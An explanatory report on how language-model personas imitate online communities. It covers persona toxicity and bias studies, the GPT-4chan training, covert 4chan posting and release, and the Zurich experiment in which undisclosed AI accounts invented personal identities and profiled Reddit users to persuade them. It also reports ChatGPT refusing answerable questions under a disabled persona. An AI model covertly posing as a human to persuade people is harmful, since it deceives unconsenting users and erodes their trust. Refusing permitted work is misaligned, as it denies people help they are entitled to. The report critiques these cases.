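In July 2025, Gab's chatbot also began replying on X to anyone who tagged its account. It posted more than 56,000 replies in a few weeks, according to Blue Square Alliance (2025), which campaigns against antisemitism. About a quarter of its posts concerned antisemitism, Jewish culture or Israel, though that figure doesn't show how many were hateful.

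### Early experiments on toxicity and ability

Researchers had warned about assigned personas well before these incidents. In *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) assigned 90 personas to a 2023 version of ChatGPT and collected more than 500,000 outputs. In the main test, they asked for comments on subjects such as countries, religions and professions, usually with the words "say something bad about". They collected five replies to each request, used an automatic tool to score each reply's toxicity from 0 to 1, and kept the highest score.

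| Persona | Average toxicity |
|---|---|
| A good person | 0.06 |
| No persona | 0.11 |
| A normal person | 0.14 |
| Businesspeople | 0.15 |
| Democratic politicians | 0.25 |
| Republican politicians | 0.27 |
| Dictators | 0.40 |
| A terrible person | 0.64 |

The paper found that a persona can make ChatGPT up to six times as toxic, but that figure applies to personas like "a terrible person", for which toxic replies are to be expected. The figures for politicians are more relevant to imitating a community, and they are still more than double the figure without a persona. The wording of the request also had a large effect. When it was simply "say something about", the average toxicity score across personas fell from 0.28 to 0.17, although more than 8% of replies still scored above 0.5.

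Personas with worse reputations also tended to be more toxic. Deshpande and colleagues asked an older model how likely each persona was to be good or bad, and its answers had a correlation of 0.7 with the persona's toxicity. The persona for a forum with a bad reputation might therefore be nastier than the forum's members. Yet GPT-4 had been too mild when it imitated users of r/The_Donald, in an experiment that asked for an ordinary reply rather than something bad. A builder can't assume that the error will go in the same direction each time.

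Personas can also make a model less competent. Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Runs Deep*, gave four models 19 personas and tested them on 24 sets of questions in subjects such as maths, law and ethics. ChatGPT's accuracy was more than a third lower with the persona of a physically disabled person or a religious person than with the persona of "a human". More than half of its errors with the disabled persona were refusals to answer, often on the grounds that the disability made the question too hard. The same model's answer to a direct question was that disability has nothing to do with mathematical ability.

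ChatGPT rarely refused to answer when given a political persona, so its errors were harder to notice. When prompted to answer as a Trump supporter, it scored 27% lower on ethics questions than as an Obama supporter. Telling the model not to rely on stereotypes made little or no difference.

The researchers instructed the model to stay true to the persona, and in one prompt to mirror its knowledge and abilities, so they had partly asked for a change in accuracy. The fault lies in the abilities the model attributed to the personas. A health researcher who used such a persona to learn what disabled patients understand about a treatment could badly underestimate them. With GPT-4-Turbo, accuracy dropped significantly on at least one test for 42% of personas, compared with 80% for ChatGPT. But *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports lower accuracy even for expert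 personas.

### Political personas in newer models

*Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a political persona changes how a model responds to propaganda. Six open models, each with 4 to 9 billion weights, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to endorse each of 7,730 tweets from the start of the war between Russia and Ukraine. Half of the tweets used a slogan, name-calling, loaded language or an appeal to fear.

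| Persona | Plain tweets | Tweets with a persuasion technique |
|---|---|---|
| Typical user | 2.92 | 2.10 |
| Left-leaning user | 3.36 | 2.41 |
| Right-leaning user | 3.43 | 3.43 |

The left-leaning and right-leaning personas rated plain tweets almost the same but differed by a full point on manipulative ones. In a second test, on passages from news articles, they differed by 0.24 points on plain text and 0.52 on manipulative text. Antelmi and colleagues did not compare these ratings with real people's, so the right-leaning persona's tolerance of propaganda may be a stereotype. The gap might also partly reflect the manipulative tweets' political slant.

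A moderator who filters posts with a persona faces a related problem. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, had six open models take the political compass test under 200,000 invented personas, then kept 400 with extreme results for each model. The models used these personas to look for hate speech. Three of them judged the same 10,000 statements, and the largest, a Llama with 70 billion weights, gave these results:

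| Persona's politics | Accuracy | Statements flagged | Hateful statements caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian right | 78.9% | 31.5% | 73.8% |
| Libertarian left | 77.9% | 36.7% | 83.5% |

The right-wing personas missed about a quarter of the hateful statements, and the left-wing personas missed about a sixth. But the left-wing personas also flagged more harmless statements, so the accuracy figures were nearly the same. A moderator who looked only at accuracy would think the choice of persona didn't matter.

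Civelli and colleagues then tested personas on 688 hateful Reddit posts aimed at political groups. The personas tended to defend their own side and play down harm to the other. This resembles motivated reasoning, in which people judge evidence by whether it suits their side. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) found that models without personas don't reproduce the human pattern, so the partisanship may well come from the persona. The bias could be realistic, since real partisans have it too. A moderator needs it to predict how a forum's members would react, but it would make a content filter unfair.

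Even a persona with no political side can affect safety. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), a sarcastic persona significantly raised harm scores for models from DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI over the first 33 turns of conversation. Personas can also improve safety. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* reports that a "Safety Monitor" persona raised the refusal rate on one set of harmful requests from 53.2% to 70.9%.

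A persona's safety also depends on how it is created. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) compared 24 personas created by a system prompt with the same personas created by altering a model's internal activity, and found that the safety ranking reversed. Safety tests of a prompted persona may therefore be a poor guide to the safety of the same persona built another way.

### When a copy misleads the people who use it

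A persona that is too mild or relies on stereotypes can do harm because it looks plausible, whereas an abusive reply is easy to notice. A moderator might ask a general model to play the regulars of a hostile forum to see how they would treat a newcomer. If the replies are grumpy but civil, the moderator may decide that the forum needs little supervision. A health researcher who questions a simulated member of a pro-anorexia community may hear doubts and advice to see a doctor, and conclude that members are readier for treatment than they are.

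Prompted personas make policymakers more likely to misjudge how divided the public is. In Pew's test, nearly all the simulated Americans agreed about trade with China, while real Americans were divided. An official who relied on the simulation would expect almost no opposition to a policy that divides the public.

Stereotypes can also make a group seem more distressed or less capable than it is. Hinostroza Fuentes (2026), in *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models*, had models react to identical headlines under different personas and rated their mood, anger, fear and sense of control, among other things. The models gave Black personas more negative feelings than White ones. Unless Black and White readers really differ in this way, a health agency that tested its announcements on such personas could tailor them to reactions that real readers don't have.

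These studies measured errors in the models' output, but none tracked decisions people made using that output. It is therefore reasonable to infer harm from the errors, but the size of that harm is unknown.

Developers still have good reasons to keep their models mild. A provider usually can't tell a moderator from a harasser, because both may send the same request. When Grok complied in public, bereaved families read its abusive posts about football disasters. That harm can't be undone, whereas a researcher who gets a misleading answer can go back to real posts. Greater realism carries risks in research too. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) warns that models that realistically reproduce the effects of authority may also become more persuasive and more likely to comply with unsafe requests.

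This is a strong argument for refusing, but a weaker one for softening an answer without saying so. A researcher who gets a refusal knows the answer is missing and can look elsewhere, but a softened answer looks like data. A provider could reduce this harm with little effort by having the model flag when it has toned down a persona.

The case for softening a group's language is much stronger for chatbots that talk to the public or post on their own. Their users seldom need its insults, and many readers never asked to see them. Someone who wants to understand a forum can ask the model to describe how members would react and estimate how many would object, without having it write the abuse.

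A model that softens what a group says is unsuitable for measuring the group's hostility, dangerous health beliefs or range of opinion. A moderator or health researcher should start with real posts, and use a model without the softening only under restricted access. A policymaker can accept politer language if the output still includes the minority's opinions, which only a survey of real people can confirm.

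## Releasing and deploying a community model: GPT-4chan and the r/changemyview experiment

In June 2022, the YouTuber and AI researcher Yannic Kilcher revealed that he had trained a model on posts from 4chan, secretly used it to post there, and put it online for anyone to download. Training a model, posting with it covertly and releasing it carry different risks, though many critics condemned them as a single act. Researchers linked to the University of Zurich later ran undisclosed AI accounts on the Reddit forum r/changemyview. They released no model, and most of the accounts' replies came from general models that had not been trained on the forum's comments.

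### Building and running GPT-4chan

Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J, an open base model with 6 billion weights, on 3.5 years of posts from /pol/, dating from 2016 to 2019. The dataset, which Papasavva and colleagues published in 2020, holds about 134.5 million posts, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?*. Training lasted one epoch, according to PromptLayer's *GPT-4chan*.

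He then ran nine copies of a bot for 24 hours. Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022) reported that they made about 15,000 posts, which he estimated was more than 10% of all posts on the board that day. That share is plausible, since the dataset averages about 105,000 posts a day. Over a few days, the bots made about 30,000 posts in total.

Users noticed the bots mainly because they posted so much. The posts came through a connection in Seychelles, so one person there seemed to be replying all over the board, more than ten times a minute. *The Strange Saga of GPT-4chan*, a forum post about the episode, describes users trying to work out who the poster was. Many were confused at first but soon decided it was a bot, according to The Gradient (2022). Even then, nobody suggested that a language model was writing the posts, which appeared about six months before the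 release of ChatGPT.

Kilcher published a video about the project on 3 June. He also announced it on Reddit, under the username ykilcher, in a post titled *This is the worst AI ever*, which linked to the weights, some code and a website where anyone could try the model. He did not release the code that posted to 4chan. The model's documentation warned that it was very likely to produce hate speech and strongly recommended against using it in the real world without strict limits.

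The weights were on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Kilcher had contacted the company before the release, but its feature for restricting access to a model wasn't ready. After a debate, staff left the weights up on the condition that the documentation carried warnings and visitors couldn't run the model on the site. Several users replied that this missed the main risk, because anyone could still download the weights and generate posts in bulk.

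Hugging Face then rushed to add the access restriction, known as gating, and had it live by 7 June, Fortune (2022) reported. Soon afterwards the company blocked downloads altogether. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and one user had copied the weights to the Internet Archive.

### How well it imitated the board

In his video, Kilcher said that the model "perfectly encapsulated" the offensiveness, nihilism, trolling and distrust of most posts on /pol/. This was only his impression, and some of his other remarks contradict it. He told Vice that his bots were "by far the mildest, most timid content" on 4chan, which would mean that they were less offensive than the board they imitated. He also said that they had made somewhat incoherent statements about themselves.

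The users' reactions are also weak evidence. Some users took the bots for a person, but a short anonymous post gives a reader little to judge by. The bots' posting rate revealed that they were bots, so we can't tell how long they would have gone undetected at a normal rate.

Kathryn Cramer, a graduate student at the University of Vermont, tried the public demo four times, using harmless tweets as prompts. She reported the results in *Decision to Post*, a thread she started as KCramer on Hugging Face. Three attempts produced output she considered "off the rails". One reply was a single racial slur, and another turned a sentence about climate change into a conspiracy theory about Jews. From this she guessed that perhaps 20,000 of the bots' posts were toxic. Four attempts are far too few to support that estimate, and they don't show how the board's real users would have answered the same tweets.

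Kilcher could have measured the model's fidelity fairly easily by keeping some threads out of the training data, having the model continue them, and comparing its replies with the real ones.

Such a test would probably have found some gaps. The training posts ended in 2019, so none mentioned the pandemic, which /pol/'s users had been living through for two years when the bots arrived. Many threads on the board also discuss images, which a model trained only on text can't see. frzr-labs' *Yotsuba*, a later remake of GPT-4chan based on Qwen 2.5 7B, can't see images either, and its developers think this is a major reason why its output sometimes stops making sense. They also say that Yotsuba consistently reproduces the board's tone and slang, but their published benchmarks cover subjects such as maths, general knowledge and bias, and none compares its posts with real ones.

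### The truthfulness score

Kilcher published a surprising result in which GPT-4chan scored slightly higher than GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often get wrong because of a popular misconception. AI Business's *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank* quotes his claim that the model was "more truthful, yes more truthful, than any other GPT out there".

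In the benchmark's multiple-choice version, a model picks the most truthful answer. GPT-J and GPT-3 did worse than random guessing because they had learned the misconceptions from their training text. GPT-4chan also did worse than guessing, but by a smaller margin. The Gradient suggests that fine-tuning made the model forget some of the misconceptions, so more of its answers were effectively random.

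A simplified example shows how forgetting can raise the score. Suppose that each question has k options, and that a model picks the popular misconception on a share m of the questions and guesses on the rest. Its expected score is

(1 − m) / k

With four options and m = 0.6, the score is 10%. If fine-tuning makes the model forget half of the misconceptions, m falls to 0.3 and the score rises to 17.5%, although the model hasn't learned any correct answers. Forgetting alone cannot raise the score above 25%, the score from guessing. As The Gradient points out, fine-tuning GPT-J on random strings of characters should therefore have produced an even better result than fine-tuning it on 4chan.

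GPT-4chan also did better on the version of the test in which models write their own answers. An answer counts as truthful if it contains no false claims, so a model can pass by refusing to answer or by saying something true but irrelevant. The grader was a version of GPT-3 trained to rate truthfulness, and it may have scored GPT-4chan's answers incorrectly because they were so unlike the ones it was trained on.

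Training on /pol/ doesn't reliably raise the score either. Yotsuba scored 48.54 on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, compared with 56.33 for the Qwen model it was built from. Its developers blame the conspiracy theories and satire in the posts. Training on Reddit posts also lowered truthfulness in Brach and colleagues' experiment. The results may differ because fine-tuning on forum posts makes a model's answers more random, which would raise a very low score and lower a better one.

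Kilcher later argued that his result exposed a flaw in the TruthfulQA benchmark. Vee (2022), in *Automated Trolling*, writes that Kilcher presented himself as a kind of red-teamer, someone who deliberately produces bad output to find a system's weaknesses. The result has some value as a criticism of the benchmark, but it is not evidence that GPT-4chan was truthful. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, gave that criticism as one reason for initially leaving the model up.

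### What the critics objected to

Arthur Holland Michel, who writes about AI for the International Committee of the Red Cross, told Vice that it seemed wrong to build such a system, post with it and then release it publicly. Others criticised only some of these steps.

Few critics objected to the training. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher in Adelaide, wrote in the Hugging Face thread that there was nothing wrong with making a model from 4chan posts and testing how it behaves. On 21 June, Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University circulated a letter titled "Condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan", which had 360 signatures by 5 July. The signatories accepted that training a model on toxic speech could be reasonable, for example to detect such speech. Researchers had already published several methods of generating hate speech for that purpose but had not released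 the models. A model trained on a cleaned version of /pol/, like the one Jiang and colleagues at Google DeepMind built, would be of little help for detecting toxic speech.

The covert posting is harder to defend. The signatories called it clearly irresponsible and noted that /pol/ had been linked to white-supremacist violence, including a mass shooting in Buffalo the month before. Oakden-Rayner objected that the bots had exposed 4chan's users, many of them teenagers, to harmful content without their knowledge, and wrote that no ethics board would have approved it.

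Kilcher replied that he was a YouTuber, not an academic, and that the project was a prank. He said people on /pol/ expect bots and foul language, so his posts had hurt nobody. But according to The Gradient's account of messages in the project's chat channel, he had first intended to write a paper about the bots as a sort of Turing test. He also recorded the bots' exchanges with users and offered the records to researchers. In these respects the prank resembled an experiment on people, but it lacked the oversight a university would have required.

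Kilcher's critics did not identify anyone who had been harmed. However, nobody followed up with the people who read the posts, and the harm critics feared, such as a bot pushing a reader slightly further towards extremism, would probably not show in the records of the conversation. Kilcher is likely right that 30,000 more insults changed little for most people on a board already full of them. The better objection is that the users never agreed to take part, which holds whether or not anyone was hurt.

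Oakden-Rayner proposed controlling access to the weights through a registration system like those for sensitive medical data. Applicants would describe their research and sign an agreement before getting the weights. MIMIC, one of the medical datasets she cited, also requires applicants to take a course in research ethics.

Kilcher asked her to name a harm that people could do with GPT-4chan but not with GPT-2, GPT-J or a database of swear words. He was partly right, because GPT-J and the 4chan dataset were public and a skilled programmer could have repeated his work. But the project took him about three months, and the release saved others that effort. He also told Vice that the model was hard to aim at a chosen target, which would make it less useful for harassing a particular person.

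Os Keyes, a doctoral candidate at the University of Washington, answered that when a harm is easy to foresee, nobody should have to wait for it to happen. This is convincing here because caution would have required little effort. Researchers could have emailed Kilcher to request the weights, as he had already arranged for them to do for the records of the bots' conversations.

Some critics of the release also objected to the letter. Dustin Tran, a research scientist at Google Brain, opposed the model's unrestricted deployment, but wrote that condemning a single independent researcher "smells of unnecessary pitchfork behaviour" and thought there were more civil and practical responses. He had a point, because the signatories noted that AI researchers lacked shared norms for releasing models but didn't propose any, whereas Oakden-Rayner had described a working system. Andrey Kurenkov, who wrote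 The Gradient's account, signed the letter but credited Kilcher with warning users about the model and contacting Hugging Face in advance.

### Covert accounts on r/changemyview

The rules of r/changemyview, the debating forum where members award deltas for persuasive replies, forbid undisclosed AI comments and bots.

From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers linked to the University of Zurich had AI-run accounts reply to 1,061 posts. They described the experiment in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a draft they shared with the forum's moderators. They excluded posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions.

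In the generic condition, the models received only the post's title and text. In the personalised condition, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the community-aligned condition, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o they had fine-tuned on comments that had won deltas, so that its replies would match the forum's style and unwritten norms.

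For each post, the system generated 16 replies, and a model picked the best one in a knockout tournament. An account then posted the winner, usually after at least ten minutes so that the reply didn't look automatic. The researchers say one of them checked every comment for harmful content.

More than half of the original posts were later deleted, which left 478 for the analysis.

| Condition | Comments that won a delta | 95% interval | Share of users it outperformed |
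|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% | 98.7% |
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% | 99.4% |
| Fine-tuned on winning comments | 9.0% | 5–14% | 88.9% |
| Human commenters | 2.7% | 2–3% | |

The comparison with human commenters is less fair than it looks. Each AI comment was the best of 16 candidates, while people usually write one. The AI accounts also invented personal histories, which honest commenters can't do. Users whose posts stayed up may have been more engaged, and so more willing to award deltas. The draft doesn't state whether the researchers also left deleted posts out of the human figure.

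The researchers wrote that forum users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments. That is weak evidence that the comments sounded human, because the forum's rules appear to discourage such accusations. When the moderators revealed the experiment, they had to explain that Rule 3 did not prevent users from discussing fake AI accounts in that thread. Reddit's own systems shadow-banned 21 of the researchers' 34 original accounts within two weeks, hiding their posts from everyone else, according to Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*.

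### What the experiment shows about the two routes

The fine-tuned model won deltas about half as often as the prompted models, but the difference is uncertain. The researchers don't give the number of posts in each condition. If they divided the 478 posts evenly, each condition had about 159, and the generic replies won about 27 deltas compared with 14 for the fine-tuned model. The standard error of the difference is

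√(0.168 × 0.832 / 159 + 0.090 × 0.910 / 159) ≈ 0.037

The 95% interval for the gap of 7.8 percentage points therefore runs from about half a point to 15 points. The personalised prompt was only 1.2 points ahead of the generic one, so personalising made no detectable difference.

Fine-tuning may not explain the gap at all. The replies in the generic and personalised conditions came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, whereas the fine-tuned replies came only from GPT-4o, so the tournament selected from a more varied set of replies in the prompted conditions. If Claude or Llama was more persuasive than GPT-4o on this forum, prompting would have outperformed fine-tuning even if fine-tuning had not made GPT-4o less persuasive.

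The experiment also measured persuasion, which is different from fidelity. A perfect imitation of the forum's members would win deltas about as often as they do. By that standard, the fine-tuned model was the closest, at 9.0% compared with 2.7% for people, but it had learned only from winning comments, so it was imitating the forum's successful comments rather than its typical ones. The researchers didn't report how closely the comments in any condition resembled members' writing. The generic condition is also a poor example of persona prompting because, as they describe it, the models received the post but no description of the community.

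The results suggest that someone who wants to sway a forum doesn't need a model trained on it, since ordinary models did at least as well as the fine-tuned one. Restricting access to community models would therefore do little to stop covert persuasion. Prompted models can also produce hateful posts, as Grok did a few months later.

The researchers decided not to publish the study, which makes further analysis hard. The draft is a short interim report written while the experiment was still under way. It doesn't include the full prompts, the number of replies from each model or a list of the comments that used an invented identity. With the data, other researchers could limit the comparison to replies written by GPT-4o, which would show whether fine-tuning or the mixture of models caused the difference in results. They could also check whether the comments with invented histories won most of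 the deltas.

### The response of the moderators, Reddit and the university

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after the comments had gone up. The moderators announced it to the forum on 26 April in CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025). The Decoder reported that 13 accounts were still active at that point and that the experiment had produced 1,783 comments.

The moderators wrote that they would have refused permission if the researchers had asked. They objected that the accounts had profiled people without their consent and had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. They added that the ethics committee had approved arguments based on values, but that the researchers had switched to personalised and fine-tuned arguments without consulting it again. They filed a complaint with the university and asked it to apologise,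 review how it had approved the study and advise against publication.

The ethics committee gave the principal investigator a formal warning and promised stricter review, including coordination with online communities before future experiments. It also told the moderators that it had no power to block publication, and that doing so would be disproportionate because the findings were important and the risks minimal. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported that Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and announced formal legal demands against the university and the researchers. All of the experiment's accounts were suspended.

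By 30 April, the researchers had decided not to publish. They first defended the experiment as too important to abandon because of the forum's rules, but later offered a full apology. The university also said that the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the study only afterwards, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. That account would make the researchers alone responsible, but it is hard to reconcile with the warning from the university's own committee and with the draft, which cites the committee's approval.

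The experiment may have harmed the forum even if it harmed no individual. In a comment quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Sarah Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell University, asked whether people would still trust that they were talking to one another. A forum that exists to change people's minds depends on that trust. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* asks why Reddit, which had detected some of the accounts during the study, banned the rest only after the moderators complained.

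The researchers argued that asking for consent would have ruined the experiment, because people behave differently when they know that someone is trying to persuade them. However, covert persuasion can be studied without involving an unsuspecting forum. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment that gave 3,160 participants a chatbot for eight weeks. For some, the chatbot quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of only 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

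People who post on r/changemyview ask for counterarguments, so their situation is more like the open conversation. Even if the delta rates are accurate, they are weak evidence of how far bots could shift the views of people who haven't invited an argument.

### Checks before a release

Gating works best when it is in place before the first upload. GPT-4chan was gated four days after its release, when people had already downloaded it more than a thousand times. Gating also helps less if the training data stays open, as the 4chan dataset did. Anyone can now find similar models, such as v2ray's *GPT4chan-8B*, whose MIT licence permits almost any use.

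Yotsuba's developers are stricter. They review each request for the weights and approve only researchers, institutions and safety teams whose credentials they can verify. Their licence forbids showing the model's output to anyone who hasn't consented, which rules out posting it in public. But they also link to a website where people can try the model, and a licence won't stop someone willing to break it. Restricting access to the weights mainly keeps out casual users and gives the developer a record of who has them.

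A builder who plans to post in a community should ask its moderators first and label the account as a bot. Moderators don't always refuse. The moderators of r/changemyview have taken part in many studies and told Retraction Watch that they were happy to provide data to researchers, especially those who approach them beforehand. A builder who is refused can still test a model on old discussions. OpenAI used a downloaded copy of the forum's data to measure how persuasive its models were.

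Ethics review failed differently in each case. Kilcher worked outside any institution that would have required it. The Zurich committee reviewed the plan for the Reddit study and called it exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to comply fully with the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding and they did neither. Review protects a community only if the committee can stop a study and has to approve any major change to it. Independent builders could ask someone outside the project to review their plans, though they aren't required to.

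Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with a machine. The provider is the person or organisation that develops the system and makes it available under its own name. Mondaq's *Is It A Bot?* explains that the rule covers bots on social networks and applies to providers outside the EU if they can foresee its use there. The information must be clear and reach people by their first interaction, so a notice hidden in the terms and conditions isn't enough. Providers don't have to give notice where it would be obvious that the other party is a machine.

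Providers of systems that generate text must also mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. Providers with systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* (2026). Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The disclosure rule appears to be meant for bots that argue with people on a forum, as the Zurich accounts did. It is less clear how the rule would apply to a lone hobbyist who releases nothing and posts under a false name. The duties of deployers, who use a system built by someone else, apply only to professional use, and Seyfarth's *European Commission Press Release* (2026) notes that some purely personal activities are excluded. A research team might also argue that the Act's exemption for scientific research covers its work.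 The European Commission has published guidelines on these questions, but they aren't legally binding.

California's bot law, in force since 2019, is much narrower. It prohibits using a bot to mislead people in the state about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into buying something or to influence their vote in an election. Clearly disclosing that the account is a bot avoids liability. Neither Kilcher's bots nor the Zurich accounts were selling anything or campaigning, so the law as passed would probably not have applied to them. Builders should check for later amendments and for the forum's own rules, which can be stricter. r/changemyview, for example, prohibits undisclosed AI comments whatever their purpose.
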